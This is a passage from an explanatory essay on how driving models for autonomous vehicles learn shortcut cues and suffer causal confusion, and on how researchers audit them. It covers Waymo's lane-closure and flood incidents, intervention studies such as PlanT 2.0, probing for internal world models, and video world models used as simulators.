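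They are still not very strong evidence. Software with no concept of a closed lane would presumably enter closed lanes all the time, and Waymo's cars must have avoided many. The software more likely groups closures together partly by how they look, so it doesn't recognize an unusual arrangement as a closure. Its understanding would then be real but patchy, and each update would extend it to the arrangements in the latest incidents and perhaps to somewhat different ones.

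Waymo could test how far the fix extends beyond the May closure by recreating that closure and varying it, as researchers have done with simulated construction obstacles. It could change the spacing of the cones, replace them with barrels, or remove the workers. The fix was narrow if the updated software avoided only the original layout. But if the software also stayed out of a lane closed with a parked lorry and a strip of tape, it would be hard to argue that it lacked the concept of a closed lane.

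### Keeping cars away from the problem

Waymo's fastest remedy for both floods and closed lanes was to narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive. The company restricted driving near flood-prone roads on the day of the San Antonio incident, without knowing exactly why the car had kept going. The restriction protects a car whether its software misjudges the water's depth or ranks its priorities badly.

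This only works if someone knows about the danger beforehand. A road authority can publish a schedule of planned closures, but not the time and place of the next crash that closes a lane, and police don't give mapmakers a schedule of traffic breaks. Flash floods are hard to forecast street by street. On 18 November, Waymo knew that the storm was coming and had already cut its fleet, but at least two cars still got stuck.

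Restrictions also make a good safety record harder to interpret. If Waymo's cars have no more accidents in floodwater on fast roads, that may be because they no longer drive there when it rains. The restrictions make passengers safer, but they rely on weather controls and map changes, rather than the car's software, to avoid floodwater. They also make the service least available when bad weather makes other ways of travelling unpleasant.

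California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect evidence without sending driverless cars past road crews.

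To show with 95% confidence that its cars fail at fewer than 1 in 1,000 lane closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure. If the chance of entering a closed lane is p each time, the chance of passing n closures without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The closures would also have to differ, because 3,000 trips past the same row of cones would show only that the software could handle that row.

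## Driving models that rely on the wrong cues

Even if a car passed 3,000 varied lane closures without a mistake, its record wouldn't show which features kept it out of the closed lanes. The planner might respond to the line of cones, the workers' orange jackets, or the traffic merging ahead. To find out, testers have to change one feature at a time and compare the planner's resulting plans.

Researchers call such a deliberate change an intervention. An intervention exposes a shortcut if the model's plan stays the same when an obstacle moves, or if the plan changes when only the colour of a parked car changes.

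### A pedestrian and some brake lights

Suppose engineers train a model on 10,000 recorded approaches to a pedestrian crossing. In every recording, another car is slightly ahead in the next lane. The recorded driver brakes whenever somebody is crossing and never otherwise. The other driver nearly always brakes for the same person, so the frequencies (which are invented) look like this:

| | Other car's brake lights on | Other car's brake lights off |
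|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 990 | 10 |
| Nobody crossing | 10 | 8,990 |

A model that brakes in response to other cars' brake lights but ignores pedestrians will match the recorded driver 99.8% of the time. It will also fail to brake for anyone who crosses when no other car is around.

Training could even favour the brake lights, because they are bright and red, while a pedestrian may be small and dimly lit. If the model detects every brake light but only 97% of pedestrians, braking for detected pedestrians produces 30 errors and braking for the lights produces 20. Braking for either produces about 10 errors, nearly all of them needless stops.

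These three rules are hard to distinguish using the recordings alone, but a tester can easily distinguish them by editing the scene. If the tester erases the lights from a scene with a pedestrian, the model that uses only the lights no longer brakes. If the tester erases the pedestrian and leaves the lights on, both models that use the lights still brake. A tester who erased only the lights would therefore miss the model that brakes for either cue.

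A careful driver might also slow down for those lights, because the other driver may have noticed someone hidden from view. Whether a model is taking a shortcut or being sensibly cautious therefore depends on which cues we judge should matter, and this gets harder to judge in real traffic.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Some cues are especially misleading because the driver's own decision produces them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A camera inside a car films both the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on this footage can predict braking very well from the indicator. When the network is driving, though, the indicator lights up only after the network brakes, so a network that relies on it won't start braking. Covering the dashboard would improve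 the network's driving, even though it would have less information.

Besides this thought experiment, the paper includes real experiments. The researchers displayed the player's previous move as a number on the screen in Atari games. In Pong, a network given this number predicted an expert's moves on unseen recordings better than a network without it, but played worse.

A car's own recent motion works like the indicator. When a human is driving, a car that started braking half a second ago probably did so because its driver noticed something, and it will probably keep braking. Once the model is driving, the car's recent motion reflects only the model's own decisions, so it no longer adds information about the road. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that is consistent with this explanation. A model that received the car's past positions matched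 held-out recordings better than one that didn't, but it had nearly twice as many collisions when it drove.

Current speed can mislead a model too. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found that some stopped and never set off again. A 30-second wait at a red light, recorded ten times a second, supplies about 300 examples of a stationary car staying still and one of it pulling away. The models had learned to apply no throttle when the car was stationary, which the researchers named the inertia problem.

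### Good scores with no cameras

In 2023, two groups showed how well a model could do in open-loop tests by relying on the car's own motion. Both used nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 short drives, mainly in Boston and Singapore.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues gave a small network 21 numbers describing the car's recent positions, its speed and acceleration, and whether it was to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network had no camera, lidar or map. Its planned path over the next three seconds was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading research model that uses cameras. VAD's plans led to fewer collisions, but only by two or three cases out of 4,819.

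The instruction to turn also revealed part of the answer, because the researchers followed common practice and set it to "left" if the human's car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. They called the network an "impractical toy" and never suggested using it to drive.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions, because those came from a human driver, and still got an average error of 0.35 metres. The error was low partly because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. They then altered VAD's inputs.

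| Input to VAD | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 m |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 m |
| Reported speed halved | 3.19 m |
| Reported speed set to zero | 6.16 m |

The results with blank cameras are much better evidence of a shortcut than the results with false speeds. A plan has to start from the car's current speed, so any competent planner that receives a false speed will produce a path of the wrong length. Blanking the cameras reduced VAD's score for detecting objects to zero, but its plans moved only 9 centimetres further from the human driver's path.

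Without the cameras, the average distance hardly changed, but the share of planned paths that ran over the edge of the road rose from 2.47% to 3.71%, and the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%.

Closed-loop tests are much harder to pass this way. On Bench2Drive, a set of short routes in CARLA, the camera-free planner scores 18 out of 100 and completes no route successfully, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). Open-loop tests can also expose the planner's weakness if the driving is varied enough. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which covers a broader range of manoeuvres than nuScenes, the camera-free planner had the largest open-loop error of the five models tested and succeeded in only 1% of closed-loop runs. The high scores of 2023 were thus partly due to a flaw in the test. But a planner can also do very well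 on a closed-loop test while relying on shortcuts that the test doesn't distinguish from the right cues.

### PlanT 2.0 and the construction site

When a model with cameras drives badly, poor detection may be the cause. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) ruled this out in *PlanT 2.0* by giving their planner the true position, size, direction and speed of the objects around it, taken from the CARLA simulator. The planner also received each object's type and a simple overhead map of the road. It learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a program that drives by hand-written rules and can handle all the simulator's standard hazards.

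The planner, PlanT 2.0, did very well on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres and 44 kinds of hazard. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), each route's score is the percentage that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for every offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that finishes a route but hits one vehicle scores 60. PlanT 2.0 averaged 92.4, compared with 97.0 for the program it imitated and 86.8 for the best sensor-based model in the comparison.

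The researchers then edited a scene in which a construction site, consisting of a warning sign with cones behind it, blocked the car's lane. The planner normally steered around the site. When they moved the site into the opposite lane, the planner swerved as if the site had not moved, presumably towards the obstacle. It also swerved when they put the site beside the road. When they returned the site to the car's lane but removed the cones, the planner ignored the sign.

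The planner responded wrongly to both kinds of intervention. Moving an obstacle made no difference to the swerve, though its position should have mattered. Removing the cones cancelled the swerve, even though a sign was still blocking the lane. The planner had apparently learned to perform a standard manoeuvre whenever cones were present. It had the exact position of every object but didn't use those positions to work out whether the way was clear.

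Another edit revealed an error like the one with the dashboard indicator. A car passing an obstacle on a two-way road has to wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic. PDM-Lite starts to turn out only when the road is free, so in its recordings, a car that is already at an angle always has a clear road. The researchers took four scenes in which oncoming traffic should have kept the car waiting, and rotated the car by hand. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The planner was using the car's angle, which results from the decision to go, as evidence that it was safe to go.

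The researchers didn't give the planner the car's speed, because in early experiments the causal confusion it created outweighed the benefit. The planner seems to have relied on the speed limit instead, which is a worse cue. When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planner moved its stopping point closer to the pedestrian, as if the car were going faster and needed longer to stop.

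Gerstenecker and colleagues blame the training data. CARLA's construction sites are so alike that a planner never needs to reason about where an obstacle is. PDM-Lite also drives too uniformly, changing lanes along nearly the same path every time. The recordings include only successful drives, so the planner has no examples of abandoning a manoeuvre or of what to do after a crash, and in some tests it hit something and kept accelerating.

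This explanation is convincing for CARLA, but it limits what we can learn from the study about real cars. Construction sites were the only static obstacles the planner received, whereas a commercial fleet records skips, fallen branches and broken-down lorries. The researchers expect their conclusions to hold for models with cameras in the same simulator, but leave open whether they hold elsewhere. They also present the edited construction sites as individual examples, so we don't know how often moving a site would make the planner fail. Waymo's cars drove between real cones in May 2026, but that was a different error, which PlanT 2.0 doesn't explain.

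The score of 92.4 also overstated the planner's ability. On CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres, the planner scored 28.6 on a related scale, less than half of PDM-Lite's 61.6. When the researchers left the test town out of the training data, the planner's score fell to 13.4.

### Auditing a planner without retraining it

Editing scenes by hand works only if someone guesses which feature to edit. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. It deletes each object in turn from the planner's internal list and scores the object's influence from 0 to 1 by how much the plan changes. It separately uses the object's position, speed and type to estimate how plausible an effect on the car is. A vehicle braking directly ahead gets a high plausibility score, and a tree well away from the road gets one near zero.

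The core of the audit score is influence × (1 − plausibility), and the method flags objects that score above 0.5. In an artificial test, the researchers built a simple planner with a deliberate fault that made it brake for mailboxes. Mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and an average plausibility of 0.06, for a score of 0.79. Vehicles in the car's path or cutting into it had almost as much influence, at 0.76, but their plausibility of 0.78 lowered their score to 0.17.

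The artificial planner also braked for billboards, but only in sunny weather. Across 400 scenes, 95% of the objects the audit flagged were shortcuts, and it found 89% of all the shortcuts. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.92. Flagging objects by influence alone scored 0.50, because real hazards also influence a plan.

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a public research planner, on 81 moments from nuScenes. Deleting an object that could plausibly matter moved the plan 9.5 times as much as deleting one that couldn't, so the planner mostly responded to the right things. But the most influential irrelevant object at each moment moved the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical relevant object (0.046). The researchers call this reliance on irrelevant objects "occasionally severe".

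That comparison makes SparseDrive look a little worse than it should. The audit covered about 50 objects at each moment, and the largest of dozens of small effects will always look big beside an average. Comparing the largest effect with that of the most influential relevant object would have been more informative.

The plausibility estimate is also based only on physics, but drivers respond to other things too. A crossing guard standing still on the pavement, off the car's path, would get a plausibility near zero, so a planner that slowed down for her could look as if it relied on a shortcut. The method is good at finding dependence on mailboxes, but it would need a broader measure of relevance to judge how a car behaves outside a school.

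### Looking for shortcuts inside the model

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, looked for shortcuts in a model's internal activity rather than in its list of objects. They studied GTRS, a research model that rates many possible paths on separate criteria, including collisions, progress and obedience to traffic lights. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent GTRS's internal activity using 256 features, only 64 of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise. Several became active when there was a car ahead.

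The researchers replaced each of these features with its average value and measured how the ratings changed. The features for a car ahead affected every rating, including the one for traffic lights. Cars ahead often stop at red lights, so the model had probably learned to use the car as a sign of the light. This resembles the shortcut of copying other drivers. It seems to have done little harm, since GTRS already scored 0.999 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights, but the benchmark may contain few scenes in which the car ahead runs a red light.

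Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features that seemed to make the ratings worse, and the model's overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the score slightly from the original model's 0.524, which is the fairer baseline. The altered model stayed on the road more reliably and had fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so part of the gain came from driving more cautiously. They chose the three features for their effects and didn't establish what the features represented, so the improvement doesn't show that they had removed a particular shortcut.

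In a second model, iPad, removing the rear camera changed none of the monitored internal features, because nothing in its training had rewarded using the rear view.

### Training the shortcut away

Retraining is a more direct remedy. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, give the example of a model whose training data shows other cars braking mainly at junctions. It may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one, and then react sluggishly when a car brakes somewhere else. Their method borrows a formula from the statistics of cause and effect:

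P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, z) × P(z), summed over every context z

Here S is a feature of the scene, such as a braking car; Y is the plan; and z is the context, such as a junction or an open road. "do(S)" means setting the feature deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur. Ordinary training weights each context by how often it accompanies the feature, while the formula weights it by how common it is overall. If 90% of the braking cars are at junctions but junctions make up 30% of the driving, the formula lowers the weight on junctions from 90% to 30%.

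Nobody can list every context on the road, so the researchers approximate them with 19 clusters extracted from the internal activity of a trained VAD model. They then train a new version of VAD that corrects for these clusters. Its average open-loop error was 0.54 metres, compared with 0.74 for the small version of VAD they started from. When they set the reported speed to zero, the error rose to 4.80 metres for the new model and 6.94 for the small version. The new model relies less on its own speed but still relies on it heavily, as any planner must to some extent.

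In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the share of routes that the model completed without an offence rose from 14% to only 19%. Even these figures may not fully reflect the model's own steering. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the benchmark's default controller can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, and demonstrated the problem on VAD.

Other remedies change what the model experiences in training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes ChauffeurNet, which randomly withholds the car's past motion so the network can't always rely on it. Another system, RAD, uses reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulation. There, a model that waits for its own brake indicator before braking will crash and lose reward, a mistake that passive imitation wouldn't teach it to avoid. Some researchers have added language models, though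 *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) warns that these may introduce their own shortcuts.

### Whether more data solves the problem

Companies with large fleets argue that models learn shortcuts because their datasets are too small. In their view, if a model is trained on millions of crossings, its data will include many pedestrians with no brake lights nearby, so it will learn to brake for the pedestrians.

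The invented crossing shows when adding recordings helps. Ten times as many recordings in the same proportions would leave the brake-light rule's accuracy at 99.8%. Suppose the engineers instead add 1,000 recordings of people crossing while the other car's brake lights are off. Braking only for the lights now fails more than 1,000 times, so the model should no longer learn that rule. But braking for either the lights or a detected pedestrian still produces about 40 errors, compared with 60 for braking only for detected pedestrians. The pedestrian rule produces the fewest errors only if the engineers also add recordings in which the lights are on and nobody is crossing. With 1,000 of those, braking for either cue produces about 1,040 errors, while the pedestrian rule still produces 60.

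The added data has to break the association in both directions, so volume alone isn't enough. Codevilla and colleagues trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving. The models trained on 10 hours did best on most tasks, especially in heavy traffic and unfamiliar conditions. With more data, a larger share of runs failed because the car wouldn't start moving. All the data came from a single simulated town, so the extra hours mostly repeated the same situations.

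A real fleet collects far more variety than that, so commercial cars may not share the faults of a model trained in one small town. Their makers also use closed-loop simulation and reinforcement learning, which should weaken any dependence on the car's own motion. Varied data helps most in common situations, where chance differences in traffic will eventually separate most cues from each other, and less in rare ones. If a fleet has recorded only 20 traffic breaks, and the police cars had their lights on in all of them, no amount of ordinary driving will teach the model whether the lights or the weaving matters. Someone has to notice the gap and fill it, which is why Mobileye built a tool to search for such failures.

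The experiments described here all tested research models (VAD, SparseDrive, GTRS and PlanT 2.0), not cars that carry paying passengers. Outsiders can't delete objects from the internal list of a Waymo or a Tesla. But chance conditions on the road sometimes change what a car encounters in much the same way as an experiment would.

A Tesla owner reported that the car stopped for a stop sign pictured on a billboard. This tested whether the car relied on a sign's appearance, because the billboard showed the red octagon where drivers had no obligation to stop. A real stop sign covered in stickers would test the reverse, since drivers must still stop even though the sign looks different. A car could pass both tests by using a map of where the real signs are, but it would then have trouble with a sign held by a road worker. The billboard incident is one owner's account, not a controlled test, and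 it doesn't show how Tesla's current software would behave.

The towed pickup in Phoenix was facing a different direction from the one it was moving in, and two Waymo cars hit it. In Austin, other drivers were not doing what the law required at a stopped school bus, but the Waymo car waited until its remote assistant gave it the wrong answer.

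## Whether driving models hold an internal model of the scene and use it

Editing a scene and comparing the resulting plans, as researchers did with PlanT 2.0, shows which features a planner responds to but not what happens inside it. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van from behind and will soon swing out around it. A driving network might hold information such as her position and speed, predict that she will swing out, and slow the car because of that prediction. But it could also hold her position without predicting anything, or predict her path correctly and still produce a plan that doesn't account for it. People who argue about whether a car has a "world model" often treat evidence for one of these three abilities as evidence for all of them.

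### How a probe works

Researchers usually train a linear probe to find out whether a network holds a piece of information. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces the method to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio.

To probe for the cyclist, researchers freeze the driving network's weights, run the network on thousands of recorded scenes, and save the numbers, perhaps 128, that one of its layers produces at each moment. They label each moment with a fact from the recording, such as whether the cyclist entered the car's lane within the next second. The probe multiplies each of the 128 numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts only the probe's weights. The researchers then test the probe on new scenes.

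The probe has to be simple, because a large network might work out the cyclist's path for itself, and its success would reveal little about the driving network. Even a linear probe can succeed without using anything the driving network has computed. If the input includes the cyclist's position now, x₁, and a tenth of a second ago, x₀, then at a steady speed her position in one second will be x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₀). This is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear probe could calculate it directly from them.

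In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) count a world model as learned only if the kind of probe that finds it in the network's layers fails to find it in the raw input. They also explain why a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Later layers might take their input from one part of a layer while the world model sits in another. In a layer with enough numbers, some weighted sum of them will probably match some simple fact about the world, whether or not that sum affects the output.

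To show that a network uses its internal information, researchers have to alter that information and check whether the output changes to match, as they did with the network trained on Othello.

### Predictions that come too late

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on three models trained with Waymo's public traffic recordings. One model imitated human drivers, another learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and the third, SMART, predicted the paths of several vehicles at once. The models received other vehicles' positions directly instead of camera images, so poor detection couldn't explain their mistakes. The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

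The probes predicted where other vehicles were going better from the models' internal activity than from the raw input, so the models had computed something about that motion. For the model that imitated humans, the gain was larger for vehicles going straight than for vehicles turning. More training data made the models better at filtering out distant vehicles, but among nearby vehicles, their internal activity didn't clearly favour approaching vehicles over those moving away.

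Before a collision, the probe's signal for the area close to the car rose sharply only in the last second. To stop from 30 mph, a car needs nearly all the distance it would otherwise cover in that second, even if it brakes hard at once. This helps explain the collisions, but it doesn't show that the models usually predict so late, because when a model predicted another vehicle's path early and avoided it, there was no collision to analyse.

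Jeon and colleagues then altered the models' internal predictions of where another vehicle would go. They shifted the model's internal numbers for that vehicle in the direction that a probe associated with a different future position. They used a second probe, on a later layer, to estimate the car's own planned path. In some cases they moved the other vehicle's predicted path into the car's way, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. The car's planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the model trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for the one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for SMART.

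This is decent evidence that the models' plans depend on their predictions at least sometimes. But the test used a probe to estimate the plans, and only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a mistake.

The models also drove worse when the researchers removed every other vehicle from the scene, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. The car left the road more often and made less progress. The models may have learned to use traffic as a guide to where the road goes, or they may have driven badly because empty roads were rare in the recordings. The problem shrank with more training data but didn't disappear.

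### Collisions with vehicles the planner had detected

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) examined collisions by camera-based planners. They ran DiffusionDrive, a public research planner, in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that builds realistic images of dangerous encounters from recorded drives. In these encounters, another vehicle is stopped in the car's path, or approaches head-on or from the side.

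The researchers counted the other vehicle as detected if the planner's detections included it at least half the time while it was 5 to 35 metres away. They used all the detections the planner receives, including the uncertain ones. By this criterion, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions.

| Encounter | Detected, collision | Detected, no collision | Missed, collision | Missed, no collision |
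|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Frontal | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

The result doesn't depend much on the cut-off. Requiring detection 30% of the time raises the figure to 97.8%, and requiring 70% lowers it to 89.3%. A second planner, SparseDrive, had detected the other vehicle in 95.8% of its collisions.

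The 95.9% is less striking than it seems, because DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 93.1% of all encounters. Most of its collisions would have followed a detection even if detection made no difference to the outcome. Over the whole test, the planner collided more often after detecting the vehicle (30% of the time) than after missing it (17%), because most of the misses involved stationary vehicles, which it nearly always avoided. In frontal encounters, it collided 56% of the time after a detection and 79% after a miss, so detection probably helped, though there were few misses to judge from. The planner still hit about half of the vehicles it had detected coming from the front or the side, which is more telling than the 95.9%.

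Seyam and colleagues call these collisions planning failures rather than perception failures. That division leaves out prediction, which comes between the two. A planner that has detected an oncoming vehicle may wrongly predict that it will stay in its lane, much as Uber's software in Tempe tracked a woman without predicting that she would cross the road. Or it may predict the vehicle's path correctly but fail to get out of the way. The study shows that the planner held the other vehicle's position, but not whether the mistake lay in the prediction or in the response to it.

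### Missing examples or a missing skill

The researchers then tried to fix both planners with 50 generated scenes each. They copied each planner's final stage and attached a small network that supplied the positions of vehicles and lanes directly, so they could test an encounter without producing video. A search adjusted an attacking vehicle's steering and acceleration to bring it into the planned path. The researchers looked for a safe escape from each attack and discarded the 15% of attacks that left none after a one-second reaction time. They turned the remaining scenes into video and trained each planner to follow the escapes, leaving its detection stage unchanged.

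The planners' collision rates in NeuroNCAP, which give the three types of encounter equal weight, changed as follows.

| Scenes added to training | DiffusionDrive | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| Recovering from small deviations | 34.7% | 23.8% |
| Scripted dangerous vehicles | 34.3% | 17.9% |
| Scenes made for the other planner | 30.8% | 15.7% |
| Scenes made for this planner | 19.2% | 12.2% |

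The planners may have just lacked examples. The researchers cite a figure that dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time, so a planner trained on ordinary recordings has hardly any chance to learn how to handle them. Fifty scenes were enough to halve the collision rate, and since detection stayed the same, the whole improvement came from using the available information better.

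The planners may not have learned a general skill. A planner that had learned to estimate where another car will be, and to stay out of that space, would benefit from almost any set of dangerous encounters. DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 percentage points with its own scenes but by only 6.7 with SparseDrive's, which suggests that it learned to handle its own weak points rather than to avoid collisions in general.

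SparseDrive's results fit this reading less well, because it kept 12.3 of its 15.8 points of improvement when it trained on DiffusionDrive's scenes. Also, the attacks that worked on DiffusionDrive were mostly vehicles cutting in, while SparseDrive's set included head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front as well. DiffusionDrive therefore had less training on cut-ins, its main weakness, when it used SparseDrive's scenes. That could explain much of its lost improvement even if it was learning something fairly general.

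Another of the study's experiments suggests that much of the improvement may not require prediction. Using the scripted scenes, the researchers trained DiffusionDrive either to follow a calculated escape or always to brake as hard as possible. Training on escapes cut its collision rate to 30.8%, and training on braking cut it to 33.1%. With one attacker and no other traffic, stopping usually prevents a collision. A planner could get most of that benefit by learning to brake when a vehicle is close and at an odd angle.

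The planners learned something that carried over to new scenes, since NeuroNCAP's encounters weren't in the training set and its images come from a different kind of software. It is unclear how far this learning extends, because every generated training scene had a single attacking vehicle and none had a pedestrian or cyclist. If a planner trained only on vehicles cutting in also got better at avoiding a cyclist who swings out around a van, that would be strong evidence that it had learned more than a list of special cases.

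### Signs of an approaching failure

A network's internal activity can also contain signs that it is about to fail. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, froze three research planners and trained a small linear readout of their internal activity to warn up to two seconds before a collision, a missed red light or stop sign, or a departure from the route. For one planner, DriveTransformer, the readout had a ROC-AUC of 0.833, which means it gave a randomly chosen moment shortly before a failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen ordinary moment 83.3% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a monitor that only checks how much the planner's recent plans and controls vary scored 0.715.

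The readout may just be detecting difficult places, such as busy junctions, where failures probably cluster, so its warnings don't establish that the planner had detected the danger and carried on. A version that used only the planner's representation of its own car gave nearly the same average warning time as the full one, so much of the signal may concern the car's own behaviour rather than the traffic around it. Liang and colleagues caution that the scores aren't causal explanations.

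The readout isn't clearly better than the simpler monitor as an alarm, either. With alarm thresholds fixed in advance, the simpler monitor warned before 60% of DriveTransformer's failures, compared with 44% for the readout, but the readout did better for the other two planners. Both alarms also went off during roughly 5% of uneventful driving, or about three seconds per minute.

### A model trained on taxi routes

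The best-known test of whether a network has an internal map comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, and involves no cameras or steering. They took the start and end points of New York taxi rides and generated routes between them through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. They then wrote each route as a list of turns and trained networks to predict the next turn, without ever giving them a map.

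The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly all of their predicted turns were legal, and a probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points.

Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, however. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore used a stricter test, which checks whether a network treats the same continuations as possible after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The network trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1, and one trained on random wandering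 scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the second network's routes, it included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others.

The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. A driver with a mental map could find another route, but the network trained on shortest routes often failed to. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance, it fell to 6%.

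Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the network trained on random wandering. From its internal activity, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To check that the network used this information, they edited its internal representation of its position to match a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the turn that would be right from the new position. It did so 8% of the time after edits towards random intersections, and never without an edit.

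The network made errors because it sometimes misidentified its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. On long routes, while the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate with frequent detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so misidentifying its position may not be the network's only problem.

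The bizarre street map was therefore poor evidence that the wandering network had no internal map. But Vafa and colleagues were largely right to suspect that the network trained on shortest routes lacked one. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections from its activity. Vafa's probe had done much better on the same kind of network, perhaps because it was scored over whole routes, in which busy intersections recur.

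The network trained on wandering routes learned a good map, while the one trained only on efficient routes learned a poor map despite performing very well on ordinary trips. This should concern companies that train cars on recordings of good driving. The comparison isn't exact, because cameras give a car far more information than a list of turns, but PlanT 2.0 showed a similar weakness after training only on successful drives.

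### World models that generate driving scenes

Some developers build a world model as a separate network. *World Models* (2018) popularised this approach in game-like environments. A large network learned to model the environment, and a much smaller one then learned to act using that model. A driving version takes recent camera images and an action, such as a path for the car, and generates the images that should follow. It can then use those images as input for the next step.

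The model described in Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) generates matching video from several cameras. Its users can specify the car's motion, the other road users, the weather and the features of the road. In December 2025, Wayve launched a successor, GAIA-3, for testing its driving software, as James (2025) reported in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*. Waymo built a similar model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo can use it to simulate things its cars have rarely or never encountered, including tornadoes and elephants. Its engineers can also replay a recorded drive with a different action, for example to check whether a car that gave way could safely have kept going.

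These models mainly serve as simulators and sources of training data. A similar video generator produced the 50 scenes for each of Seyam and colleagues' planners. A few research systems, such as Drive-WM, also generate possible futures for a planner to choose between. Only this last use gives the car a world model that it uses while driving. Errors still matter in the other uses, because a planner trained in a simulator with unrealistic brakes may learn to brake too late.

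### Physics and alternative actions

A generated video can look perfect and still show physically impossible motion. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 11 metres to stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, which is typical of dry tarmac, and about 46 metres at 0.2, which is more like packed snow. The distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g gravitational acceleration. A video of a car stopping in 11 metres on snow would look natural to most people.

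Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *VehDyn*, tested 12 openly available video models for errors like this. They combined a driving simulator with engineering software that calculates the forces on tyres and suspension, and ran every combination of their chosen vehicles, speeds, manoeuvres and levels of road friction. They then estimated the car's motion from each generated video and compared it with the correct motion. Ten of the 12 models came within 20% of the reference score for the car's path. DrivingWorld scored highest on whether the motion was physically possible and changed correctly with the conditions, at 91.6% of the reference score, while nine of the other models reached 78% or less.

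Visual quality was a poor guide to physical accuracy. DrivingWorld ranked first for physics but ninth for visual quality. A model called Epona usually adjusted the car's motion in the right direction when conditions changed, but often had it accelerate, brake or turn harder than the tyres would allow.

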